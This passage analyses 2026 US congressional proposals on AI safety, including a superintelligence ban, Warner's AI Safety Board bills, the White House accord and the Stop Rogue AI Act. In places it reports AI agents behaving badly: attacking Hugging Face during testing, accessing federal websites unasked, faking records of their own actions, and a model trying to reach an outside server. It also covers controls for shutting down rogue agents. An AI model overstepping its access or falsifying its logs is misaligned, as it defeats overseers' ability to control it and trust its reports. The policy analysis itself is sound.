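Stan reports that the pause would start immediately and cover systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more. The Romney group's bill, the Hawley and Blumenthal bill and the FRONTIER Act all use a threshold ten times higher. Under the earlier assumptions, a training run at this bill's threshold costs about $14 million, so the pause would stop well-funded start-ups as well as the few companies that the other bills mainly concern.

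The pause would end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Stan describes no deadline for either condition. A new secretary would need Senate confirmation, and federal agencies normally have to publish a draft rule and consider public comments before making it final, which often takes more than a year. The pause could easily last two years. Opponents of AI could prolong it by holding up the secretary's confirmation. A president who disliked the law could end it within months by quickly staffing the department with sympathetic officials who issue weak rules. A fixed minimum and maximum length would limit both kinds of manipulation.

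A pause on development could also hinder safety work. If a company discovers that one of its models tends to attack other computers, it will usually want to train the model further to remove the tendency, which is development. Neither release mentions an exception for this. The department is supposed to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, but it would not be operating for most of the pause. The sponsors should make sure that companies can retrain a model to make it safer during that time.

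After the pause, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department. This is close to the licensing that Hawley and Blumenthal proposed in 2023 and later gave up. According to Tom's Guide, the department could also order a company to disconnect a system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative. The AI Kill Switch Act contains a similar power.

### Dissolving a company

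A company that violated or tried to circumvent the ban or the pause would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". According to MeriTalk, this legal action forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. The company could also forfeit assets and intellectual property connected with the violation. The sponsors compare the bill's prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

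Fines alone might not deter a company that expected superintelligence to be worth trillions of dollars, which is a reason to have a penalty that no profit can outweigh. But officials may never dare to use it. Google DeepMind, for example, is part of a company whose search engine and email service billions of people rely on. American prosecutors have been wary of destroying large firms since 2002, when a criminal conviction brought down the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. The Supreme Court overturned that conviction three years later. Revoking a company's charter to develop AI would be a more believable threat, because it would end only the dangerous business.

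### The case for a ban

Sanders's main argument, as he told reporters, is that if AI companies' leaders acknowledge they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. His office noted that Meta and OpenAI said in 2025 that they would stop development if they could not keep a system safe, and that Anthropic made a similar promise in 2023. The sponsors believe the bill would hold the companies to these promises. Casar added that no other industry regulates itself through voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk.

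The pledges are real but conditional. A company could accept that it should stop when a model becomes too capable for its safeguards, and still argue that the summer's incidents came from badly isolated tests, which it could fix without stopping. The pledges do show that the companies can imagine a point at which stopping is right. At present, each company decides for itself when it has reached that point, while competing with others that may decide differently. A statute would at least take that decision away from the people who lose money by stopping.

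Some of the companies' own employees endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems team, said that superintelligence could go "either extremely right or extremely wrong" and that nobody should play such games, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said an "existential catastrophe for humanity" was the most likely outcome of the current path. Both work for companies the bill could shut down, so self-interest doesn't explain their position. But they chose to speak out and come from very large workforces, so their statements don't show how many colleagues agree with them.

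Supporters also argue that Congress should ban superintelligence instead of testing it, because testing requires some idea of what a safe result looks like. Nobody has one for a system more capable than its testers, and a mistake might be irreversible. Under a ban, officials would not have to judge whether a superintelligence is safe, although they would still have to judge whether a system is one.

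Some groups that share the sponsors' worry would not go this far. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which endorsed the AI Kill Switch Act, said Sanders and Casar deserved credit but "a more measured approach" was necessary.

### China

The pause would bind American companies immediately, while an agreement with China could take years or never come. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. If American developers were nine months ahead and a pause stopped their progress for two years, Chinese developers who kept their pace would end up 15 months ahead.

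The bill would make it American policy to seek agreements against superintelligence worldwide, coordinate with allies and use tools such as export controls. Sanders compared this to the nuclear arms treaty that Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev. The comparison supports negotiating with a rival but only weakly supports pausing first, since Reagan did not give up American missiles before Gorbachev signed. The 1987 treaty also relied on inspectors counting missiles. Training runs are harder to count, though a data centre large enough for one is difficult to hide.

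Supporters have a stronger reply. If superintelligence would escape the control of whichever country built it, the United States gains nothing by building it before China. For those who accept that premise, this is a good defence of the permanent ban. It is a much weaker defence of the pause, because a model trained with 10²⁵ operations is useful to businesses and armies and mostly does what they ask. The sponsors could separate the two measures, banning superintelligence immediately and making the length of the pause depend on what China does. Meanwhile, export controls on chips might reduce the problem by slowing Chinese developers.

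Campaigners are seeking similar bans elsewhere. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that there is a campaign in Britain and that ControlAI says it is working with legislators in other countries. Bans in allied countries would make it harder for a company to avoid the American ban by moving, but the objection about China would remain.

### Enforcing a permanent ban

Only companies with enormous data centres could attempt superintelligence today, so a regulator would have few places to watch. That may not last if the computing needed for a given capability keeps halving every eight months, the rate MIRI cited. For a model that takes 10²⁵ operations now, ten years at that rate would mean:

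- 10 years ÷ 8 months = 15 halvings, which divide the computing by 2¹⁵, or about 33,000.
- 10²⁵ ÷ 33,000 = about 3 × 10²⁰ operations.
- At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a single chip would finish in about nine days.

The trend may well slow long before then, and superintelligence might need far more computing than this model. But a permanent ban has to work for as long as the trend continues. Eventually the government would have to choose between monitoring ordinary computers and accepting that it could not enforce the law.

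Someone could accept all of this and still support the bill. If the ban held for ten years against the few companies now able to break it, researchers would have ten more years to learn how to control such systems. This is a good argument for a long ban, but less clearly one for a permanent ban.

### Lost benefits and concentrated power

Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI systems and said he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. Scientists could keep using today's models, and a drug company could train a specialised model below the threshold. The downside of the pause would therefore be a delay in better general-purpose models. This is tolerable for most users, but it may not be for a patient who would have benefited from a faster discovery.

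The permanent ban would have a greater downside if superintelligence ever became safe. Even Cerón Uribe, who endorsed the ban, thinks superintelligence could go extremely well. In the statement Sanders quoted in March, Hinton, Bengio and others called for a prohibition that could be lifted once there was "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in". The September releases describe no conditions for lifting the ban. Congress could still repeal it, but opponents of repeal could filibuster. Writing the scientists' two conditions into the bill would keep the ban just as strict today and give a later Congress an agreed test for lifting it.

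The sponsors present the bill as a check on concentrated power, arguing that the alternative is to let "a handful of Big Tech CEOs write their own rules". But the bill would also concentrate power in one department, which would decide who may build advanced AI and whose secretary the president could dismiss. The bill would protect companies that already had charters from new rivals, and the secretary could reward friendly companies. President Trump, who told the United Nations that his government would "only encourage superintelligence", would have appointed the first secretary.

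It is also unclear whether the ban would bind the federal government. According to the releases, no "person or entity" may develop superintelligence. Courts usually presume that "person" in a statute does not include the federal government, and it is unclear whether adding "entity" changes that. If the ban stopped private companies but not the Pentagon, whoever was president could control the most powerful technology ever built. A sentence applying the ban to federal agencies would prevent this.

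### Support in Congress, and two related plans

Sanders, an independent, and Casar, a Democrat, are the only sponsors named in the releases and the launch coverage. There is no sign that a Republican has joined them. The closest Republican connection was a September conference on AI that Sanders attended alongside Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump.

*Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reports that progressives see the ban as a top priority for both Congress and possible Democratic presidential candidates. Sanders and Casar said in September that it should be near the top of the agenda if Democrats won both chambers (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*). Democrats have since won both, but the bill is still in committee and will lapse in January. Like the other bills, a reintroduced version would need Republican votes in the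 Senate and Trump's signature.

Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, has his own proposal, the Human Control Over AI Act. On the day Sanders and Casar introduced their ban, he called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". This is a more modest aim than a worldwide ban and a more practical first step, because neither country could trust the other to keep a ban without inspections. If the new House renews the select committee, Khanna could become its chair and hold hearings on how such inspections would work.

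Abdul El-Sayed, a Michigan Democrat elected to the Senate in November, has proposed a related plan. He can't introduce it as a bill until he takes office in January.

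## The failed Senate attempts of September 2026

While Sanders and Casar were working on their ban, three senators with far more influence over the Senate's agenda were negotiating a narrower bill. They were John Thune of South Dakota, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota, a Democrat. The talks stalled before the senators published any text. On 29 September three other Democrats tried to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board, and Cruz blocked it.

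### The Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft

Most of what is publicly known about the draft comes from unnamed aides and lobbyists who spoke to Reuters, and the terms were still changing. The bill would apply only to the most capable models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Their developers would have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks.

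In ordinary negligence law, a duty of care obliges people to take reasonable precautions against harm they can foresee. A driver who skids on ice has not necessarily breached it, but one who ignored worn-out brakes probably has. Courts usually apply the test after somebody gets hurt, but the senators wanted officials to apply it earlier. The commerce secretary could ask a company to prove it was taking reasonable steps, and could send government auditors to test its products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

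The strength of the duty depends on what would count as "reasonable", which Reuters could not find out. Suppose a developer tests a model's hacking skills on computers the company believes are cut off from the internet, and asks nobody outside to check. The company may well comply if "reasonable" means what most developers do, but probably doesn't if it means what a careful security expert would do after the attack on Hugging Face. Such a flexible standard has the advantage that it can become stricter as knowledge improves, without Congress amending a number in the law. But a company can't be sure in advance whether it has complied.

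The government could also block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power officials would have. If officials could block a model on their own authority, it would stay off the market while the company sued. If they first had to persuade a judge, the model might be available for months before a ruling, which would be too late if its weights were public and it could help someone make a pathogen.

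The part of the draft on federal courts would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks, a form of preemption like the FRONTIER Act's. In their letter of 16 September, ARI and allies including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies asked Congress not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones.

It is unclear whether the draft covered loss of control. A duty to prevent catastrophic risks could include it, but Cruz wrote on X that he, Thune and Klobuchar were working on biological and nuclear threats, which suggests a bill about misuse, like Romney's. By contrast, the incidents that had made the subject urgent that summer involved agents doing things nobody had asked them to do.

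### Why the talks stalled

On 10 September the draft looked like the Senate's best chance for an AI safety bill. Sources told Gold that no other such bill was viable before 2027 (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026). A day later, Gold reported that the negotiators disagreed over how far the bill should go (*Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, 2026). According to Stan, the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models.

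Cruz had scheduled a committee markup before the August recess but cancelled it, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. In September he said the committee might hold one after all. By mid-September the chance to act before the election was almost gone, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*.

On 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that the committee would not act before the election, as Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Cruz said that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill" and that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session. He said this frustrated him.

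On 14 September President Trump suggested that he would not sign new rules for AI, which made an agreement less attractive to both sides. Republicans who supported the draft would be defying the president, and Democrats would be conceding preemption, which many of their party's allies opposed, all for a bill that might never become law. Democrats may also have expected to negotiate from a stronger position after the election.

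### Warner's two bills

Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, had started with a much broader plan. His office's *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda* (2026) describes the "Framework for America's AI Future" he presented in a speech on 21 July, which ranged from data centres to preparing workers for economic change. In remarks prepared for the speech and published in Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026), he drew on his years overseeing the intelligence agencies to argue that the worst national security failures often come when officials see a threat but do nothing until there is a crisis.

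The safety part of the package, the Secure A.I. Development Act (S. 5061), would require developers of frontier models to give the National Security Agency (NSA) the weights and technical details of a new model at least 21 days before putting it on the market, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). A company that refused would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available, a tenth of the minimum under S. 2938, the Hawley and Blumenthal bill.

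The bill would not have let the NSA stop a release or make a company fix anything. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, explains that the agency's director would only share guidance, which companies could choose to follow. The bill also defined a frontier model by what it can do, with no fixed compute threshold. MIRI had recommended this kind of definition in 2024, while admitting that developers can't apply it until training is over.

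In September Warner proposed a second bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* lists two other Democrats, Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey, as cosponsors. The terms reported in Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) show that the bill was narrower than Warner's July package but much stricter about safety.

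| | July bill | September bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the model before release | The NSA | A new AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department |
| Minimum time before release | 21 days | 45 days |
| Safety rules | Guidance that companies could ignore | Technical standards and security controls that the board could enforce |
| Reports of incidents | Voluntary | Within 30 days, or 72 hours if there is an imminent threat to national security |

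Developers would also have to put safety plans in place. The 45 days of access would have done little about the attack on Hugging Face, because it happened during internal testing. The board's security controls look more useful, since they would apply to developers and could cover how a company isolates its tests.

The reporting deadline is a weakness. The attack was over by the time OpenAI found out about it, so the company's lawyers could have argued that no threat was imminent. OpenAI would then have had 30 days to report it, compared with 15 days under the AI Kill Switch Act and three days under the FRONTIER Act.

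### Cruz's objection on the Senate floor

On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill, which did not yet have a number, by unanimous consent. A single objection defeats such a request. Warner called his request "really simple" and said the sponsors had pared the bill down as far as they could. He argued that if Congress failed on safety, it might also fail on jobs, liability and national security. He said every senator he had spoken to, in either party, thought Congress needed to act.

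Cruz objected. He said he shared the concern about AI safety and was still working with Thune and Klobuchar, but he opposed Warner's bill for three reasons. He said it would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also said that federal standards must deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws", and that Congress must not legislate on AI "hastily or in a closed manner", without both parties.

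Cruz's complaint about procedure has some merit. The Senate would have created a regulator for one of the country's most important industries without a markup, an amendment or a recorded vote, and all three sponsors were Democrats. But Cruz chairs the committee that would normally do this work, and he had cancelled its markup in the summer, so Warner and his colleagues could hardly have used the usual process without his help. They probably expected him to object, and by making the request they got him to do so in public.

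The disagreement about judges is more substantial. A judge would be independent of both the company and the president, whereas a board inside the Commerce Department might come under pressure from the White House. That could matter to Democrats as much as to Cruz. But judges only decide disputes that other people bring to them, so they can't inspect a model before anyone complains, and few could evaluate a test of its hacking skills. A board that tests models, with quick court review when it tries to restrict one, would combine the strengths of both. The negotiated draft already had a similar structure, with government auditors and a right to sue, so Cruz and Warner may be closer on this point than their exchange suggests.

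### Does the government already have enough power?

Trump argues against legislation on the grounds that officials already have adequate tools to regulate and prosecute technology companies. The events of June offer some support for this, because the administration acted quickly and could adapt its approach from one model to the next. The Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models, and Trump signed an order inviting developers to submit models for federal review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, judged that the order exceeded any previous federal intervention in the AI industry, although it was formally voluntary.

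Senator Mark Warner had already answered this argument in an August letter to the administration. He and four other Democratic senators asked about unpredictable decisions and opaque standards for judging a model's risk, according to his office's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). Members of both parties had also demanded to know the legal basis for the export controls, and a legal technology company had sued over them. When the department lifted the controls, it reserved the right to reconsider.

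The senators had the stronger argument. Officials can restrict a model, but a developer has no reliable way to know in advance what would lead them to do so. Prosecution is no substitute, because it comes after the damage and, under hacking laws, often requires proof of intent. A company could also stop taking part in a voluntary review.

### China and the cost of 45 days

House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that if Congress held an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Washington scrambles to meet calls for AI guardrails*, a repost of a CNBC report. AP's *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) reports that Trump said the race would have a winner and a loser, with no "second place". He had also claimed that President Xi would do nothing to hinder AI. If he is right about Xi, an American safety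 rule would slow only the United States, and the country that wins the race may gain a lasting military advantage.

Warner presented his July agenda as a way for the United States to lead the world in developing AI responsibly. Thune, who sponsored neither of Warner's bills, told reporters more directly that Congress could put guardrails around the most serious threats "without in any way harming" the country's ability to stay ahead.

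Thune's claim is a little too strong, since 45 days of access could cause some delay. If a company finished a new model at the start of each quarter, gave it to the board that day, and would otherwise have released it immediately, customers would get each model 45 days later. The delays would not add up, because the company could train the next model while the board examined the last one. A company that already gave the government a full 30 days would lose only 15 more. Trump said that the United States was "leading by a lot", and a lead of that kind can survive a six-week delay. The bill would do more harm if the board's standards were so demanding that companies had to retrain their models.

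### Innovation, and whom to trust with safety

Johnson also warned against measures that would "smother American innovation", Solender reported. In an interview the day before the White House meeting, he rejected both a moratorium and "hyper-regulation", but said he wanted to balance innovation and oversight (The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet*). Trump expected AI and data centres to become the greatest engine of economic development in history. In his post of 14 September, he complained that Google wanted to build a huge plant in Finland because permits were too hard to get in the United States.

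The Finnish example shows how rules can push investment abroad, but it concerns building permits. Warner's bill would not control where companies put data centres or impose a moratorium. The objection applies better to the board's enforceable standards, because a cautious board could make them expensive to meet, and nobody would see the products companies decided not to build as a result.

Schatz replied on the Senate floor by asking whether companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves when they could be raising their share price instead. (An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares to the public.) He said the question was not about any individual chief executive. Anthropic hoped to go public as early as November and reportedly warned investors in its prospectus that AI might pose existential risks. An executive who sincerely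 believes that warning still has to answer to shareholders, so Schatz's argument applies even to well-meaning companies. It does not show that a government board would make better decisions.

Trump was suspicious of the companies' requests for regulation. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that could bankrupt them. He described efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy", according to AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing* (2026). Some rules hurt a company's smaller rivals more, so it is reasonable to ask what the company gains from regulation. But if the rules would ruin the companies, as Trump suggested, their request for them is a reason to take the danger more seriously.

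### Does Congress know enough to legislate?

Johnson also said that AI legislation can't be rushed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), and on 29 September he promised that lawmakers would "continue to assess and further deliberate". Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, suggested bringing companies together to find out what rules they could impose on themselves, perhaps with some form of certification. The strongest argument for waiting or relying on industry rules is that companies understand their systems far better than legislators do, and that Congress may take years to correct a mistake in a statute while the technology changes every few months.

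Warner's bill avoids part of this problem, because Congress would only need to decide that technical standards should exist. The board would write them and could presumably revise them. Congress had also been deliberating since at least 2024, when a bipartisan Senate working group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, but little followed. Warner told AP that Congress never does anything "until we have a holy heck moment".

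Kim answered Tillis the day after Cruz's objection. At Hawley's hearing on rogue agents, Kim warned that voluntary measures were not enough to protect critical infrastructure, Krishnan reported. By then OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had accessed the websites of three federal agencies, which the industry's expertise had not prevented.

### The White House accord

On the day Cruz objected, Trump had lunch at the White House with executives including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House later released a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). Trump and the heads of six companies signed it. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump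 would name someone to oversee it.

Its starting point is that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Warner's bill starts from the opposite assumption, that a public body should set the standards. The practical differences follow from this:

- Under the accord an external auditor reviews the company, whereas the bill would give a federal board the model itself 45 days before release.
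- A company that broke the accord would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger. Under the bill, the board could enforce its standards by law.
- The accord binds only its signatories. The bill would apply to every frontier developer, including one that had refused to sign anything.

The accord had one advantage over the bill. It was already in place, so companies could start on it immediately, and a good external auditor might find problems long before a new federal board had hired its staff. A company's directors are also more likely to hear bad news if one of their committees has the job of asking for it. When reporters asked Trump why he trusted technology leaders to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people." Trust in particular people is a weak basis for a safety policy, because the people in charge can change.

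The document also suggests that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A senator could quote that sentence to a Republican colleague who thinks any AI law would betray the president. But the steps Trump signed are milder than Warner's, and a law that only copied them would leave out the board and its access to models.

### Cantwell's framework and the Senate after the election

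Warner promised on 1 October to keep pushing his bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Schatz wanted the Senate to return before the election if AI caused a catastrophe, and otherwise to deal with the issue in the lame-duck session. He called AI perhaps the most transformative technology in human history and said that agents were already causing real harm (Grube, 2026, *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*).

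In early October Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Commerce Committee in January, published her framework on catastrophic AI risk. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes it as comprehensive. It includes a duty to report loss of control over agents, a danger Cruz did not mention when he described the negotiated draft. Like the senators' 2024 framework, it is a plan that still has to be turned into a bill. Cantwell had already given her views on the negotiated draft, so she knows where those talks stalled.

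Since the election, senators have mostly argued about which committee should handle AI. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, proposed a select committee to bring the work together and complained of "a perception that we haven't done anything". He wanted strong requirements for outside evaluation and clear rules for holding companies accountable. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports that Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, supported the idea, while Ron Wyden of Oregon wanted to see the details first. Cruz said taking AI away from the existing committees "makes no sense".

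A select committee could consider the whole of a bill that touches commerce, defence and criminal law. But it would take time to set up, and if it had no power to report legislation, Cantwell's committee would still have to do the work. On 1 December Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer of New York as their leader over Van Hollen. Schumer had not said whether he wanted a new committee, according to Lau and colleagues, though his office promised an ambitious AI agenda for January.

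There is no sign that the Senate has voted on Warner's bill since the election, or that Cruz has held the lame-duck markup he mentioned. Cruz will lose his committee chair in January, but as a senator he can still block any request for unanimous consent.

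## How these members find partners in the other party

Mark Warner took his bill to the Senate floor without a Republican cosponsor, and a Republican blocked it. Most other members who have written bills on extreme AI risk found a partner in the other party first, though often only one.

### The party counts

The table counts sponsors and cosponsors named in announcements, bill trackers and press reports by the dates shown. The official lists on Congress's website may include members who joined later.

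| Bill | Democrats | Republicans | Independents | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch bill, House | 21 | 5 | 0 | 2023 |
| Nuclear launch bill, Senate | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2023 |
| Romney group's bill | 2 | 2 | 1 | December 2024 |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's S. 2938 | 1 | 2 | 0 | March 2026 |
| Responsible AI Defense Act | 2 | 0 | 0 | June 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 1 | 1 | 0 | September 2026 |
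| Stop Rogue AI Act | 1 | 1 | 0 | September 2026 |
| Warner's September bill | 3 | 0 | 0 | September 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 1 | 0 | 1 | September 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | 1 | 1 | 0 | October 2026 |
| American AI Security Act | 1 | 1 | 0 | November 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (12 members in all) | At least 1 | At least 2 | – | November 2026 |

The FRONTIER Act had six backers in mid-September, according to WLRN, and 12 two months later. None of the other bills, except the House version of the nuclear bill, has more than five named backers.

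Any Republican who put their name on one of the 2026 bills was willing to support a binding rule in public while the president opposed such rules. But Republican support is a weak predictor of how far a bill will get. The nuclear launch bill had 26 backers in the House, five of them Republicans, and never came to a vote. The Responsible AI Defense Act, by Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed, had no Republican cosponsor, yet the Republican majority on the Senate Armed Services Committee put much of it into the draft defence bill.

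### Sharing a committee

Hawley and Blumenthal began working together by running a subcommittee. Obernolte led the House task force on AI with Lieu and sits on the Energy and Commerce Committee with Trahan. Members who meet every week can learn what a colleague might trade long before either writes a bill.

In May 2025, House Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on states enforcing their AI laws. At a hearing of an Energy and Commerce subcommittee, Trahan called the ban bad policy but agreed that a patchwork of state laws was "not good for innovation, business or consumers", according to TechTarget's *State AI law moratorium shapes congressional debate*. A year later, she and Obernolte published a draft that exchanged limits on state laws for federal duties. Anyone on the committee could have seen from her remarks that a bargain was possible, though they don't prove that the partnership began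 there.

Cruz and Klobuchar also share a committee, Commerce, but their talks stalled. Sharing a committee can help little when the bill goes to a different one. Hawley and Blumenthal both sit on Judiciary, but the Senate referred S. 2938 to Commerce, where neither has a vote.

### National security

On 18 November 2026 Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, warned the White House that AI was finding and exploiting software flaws faster than defenders could respond. They asked for strong security standards for autonomous agents and quicker deployment of defensive AI tools, according to Freedom Bunker's *AI Is Outrunning America’s Cyber Defenses* (2026). In October they had asked for a national strategy on AI safety and cyber defence.

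One of their examples was a Chinese-developed model that tried to connect to a server in China while the Canadian company Cohere was testing it. The senators noted that this did not establish malicious intent, and the attempt failed because the test environment had no internet connection. The case could give senators a reason to sign whether they were worried about Chinese espionage or uncontrolled agents.

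Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, went further with the American AI Security Act, which they introduced on 10 November. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before releasing it. The agency would check whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and the developer would generally have to follow its recommendations before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the agency would have 30 days for the review, with a possible 30-day extension. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

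The bill is mostly about misuse. It probably appeals to both parties partly because it relies on the NSA, which already exists and has the security clearances that Gottheimer says outside testers lack.

National security alone can't explain these partnerships, though. Warner made much the same argument, but both cosponsors of his September bill were Democrats. Lawler accepted a stronger NSA review than the one in Warner's July bill, so Republicans may have objected less to government testing than to the new regulator in Warner's September bill. Trump and Johnson also appeal to national security when they argue that rules would help China.

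### Distrust of large technology companies

Hawley, Blumenthal and Blackburn all had grievances against technology companies before they took up extreme AI risk. Distrust of these companies also unites groups outside Congress that agree on little else. Public Citizen, a progressive consumer group, and the Institute for Family Studies, which promotes marriage and family life, both signed the September letter to Senate leaders that ARI published.

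Daniel Cochrane, a senior fellow at the institute, said Congress had "fiddled under the influence of big tech lobbyists" while Republican states such as Texas, Florida and Utah acted, according to WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). A Republican who shares this view can support regulating AI companies without seeing it as a concession to Democrats.

Distrust of AI companies does not explain Obernolte and Trahan's partnership. Obernolte made his money in software, and the FRONTIER Act would give AI companies the single national rule that many of them want. Distrust also hasn't led any Republican to sign on to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Sanders and Steve Bannon both called for restrictions on AI at the same Washington event on 15 September, but a Republican who agrees with Bannon about the companies may be just as distrustful of the new federal department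 that Sanders proposes.

### Incidents, and the Stop Rogue AI Act

Eight bills in the table have sponsors from both parties. Three date from the 39 months before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, and five from the four months after. Two of those five, the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act, came out only two days after the disclosure, so their sponsors had found each other earlier. That leaves three bills, two of them by Gottheimer and Lawler, as possible evidence that incidents create partnerships.

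Solender argues that the parties now cooperate most often in response to crises. He cites the laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns that Congress passed in 2021 and 2022, after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. President Biden supported all three, whereas members who responded to the summer's incidents had to work against the president's wishes.

The Stop Rogue AI Act is the clearest case of a bill prompted by the attack. On 3 September, Rep. Mike Lawler's office linked the two in the headline of *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). Gottheimer and Lawler announced the bill on 9 September and had introduced it by 21 September. It would have NIST develop standards for finding, monitoring and shutting down dangerous agents inside government and corporate networks, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026).

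WLRN's description of the standards suggests how they would work. If a bank noticed software reading customer records at night, it could check a register of its agents to see whether this one was listed, who built it, and whether its job included reading those records. If the software wasn't listed or reading the records wasn't part of its job, the bank would shut it down.

This puts the safeguard on the network where an agent turns up, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act puts it on the company that runs the model. A shutdown order might not reach a copy of a model that had escaped its developer, but a bank could still use the safeguard against it. NIST is not a regulator, however, so a bank could ignore the standards unless Congress or another agency made them compulsory.

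An agent could also hide its actions. According to MeriTalk, researchers investigating the attack on Hugging Face found that agents had faked records of their own actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts examined. The researchers described the faking as small-scale, but the standards would still need to call for records that an agent cannot alter.

Gottheimer soon wanted more than standards, and said in CBS News' *N.J. Rep. Josh Gottheimer calls for artificial intelligence guardrails with bipartisan bill* that the government should test new models itself and demand changes before their release. He announced the American AI Security Act on 18 September, nine days after the Stop Rogue AI Act. The earlier, more modest bill may have helped him and Lawler agree on the stricter one, though they may equally have been working on both all along.

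Incidents explain much less about the older partnerships. Lieu and Buck worked together on nuclear launch in 2023, and Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938 ten months before the attack on Hugging Face. Trump and Johnson knew about the same incidents as everyone else but concluded that Congress should not hurry.

### Outside groups, briefings and money

Qazinform's *U.S. lawmakers propose AI 'kill switch' legislation* reported that ControlAI, Americans for Responsible Innovation, the AI Policy Network and the Alliance for Secure AI supported the AI Kill Switch Act. These launch-day endorsements show that the groups liked the finished text, but don't show that they wrote the bill or introduced its sponsors to each other. Better evidence of influence is that Encode helped develop the nuclear provision that became law in 2024, and that Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network testified about loss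 of control at a hearing Moran attended a year before sponsoring the bill.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, briefed members of Congress in September 2026. Any effect of the briefing would be hard to isolate, because a researcher's public resignation from Anthropic, the Beyer letter and the first Gottheimer and Lawler bill all came in the same month.

Senators from both parties can hear from the same experts and still not produce a law. This happened after 2023, when Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, organised nine private "AI Insight Forums" at which technology executives and other guests spoke to senators. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, complain that the resulting report emphasised funding and paid little attention to safeguards. They blame the secrecy, because neither the press nor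 the public learned why Congress needed to act. However, they are advocates who had opposed private meetings from the start, and Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations.

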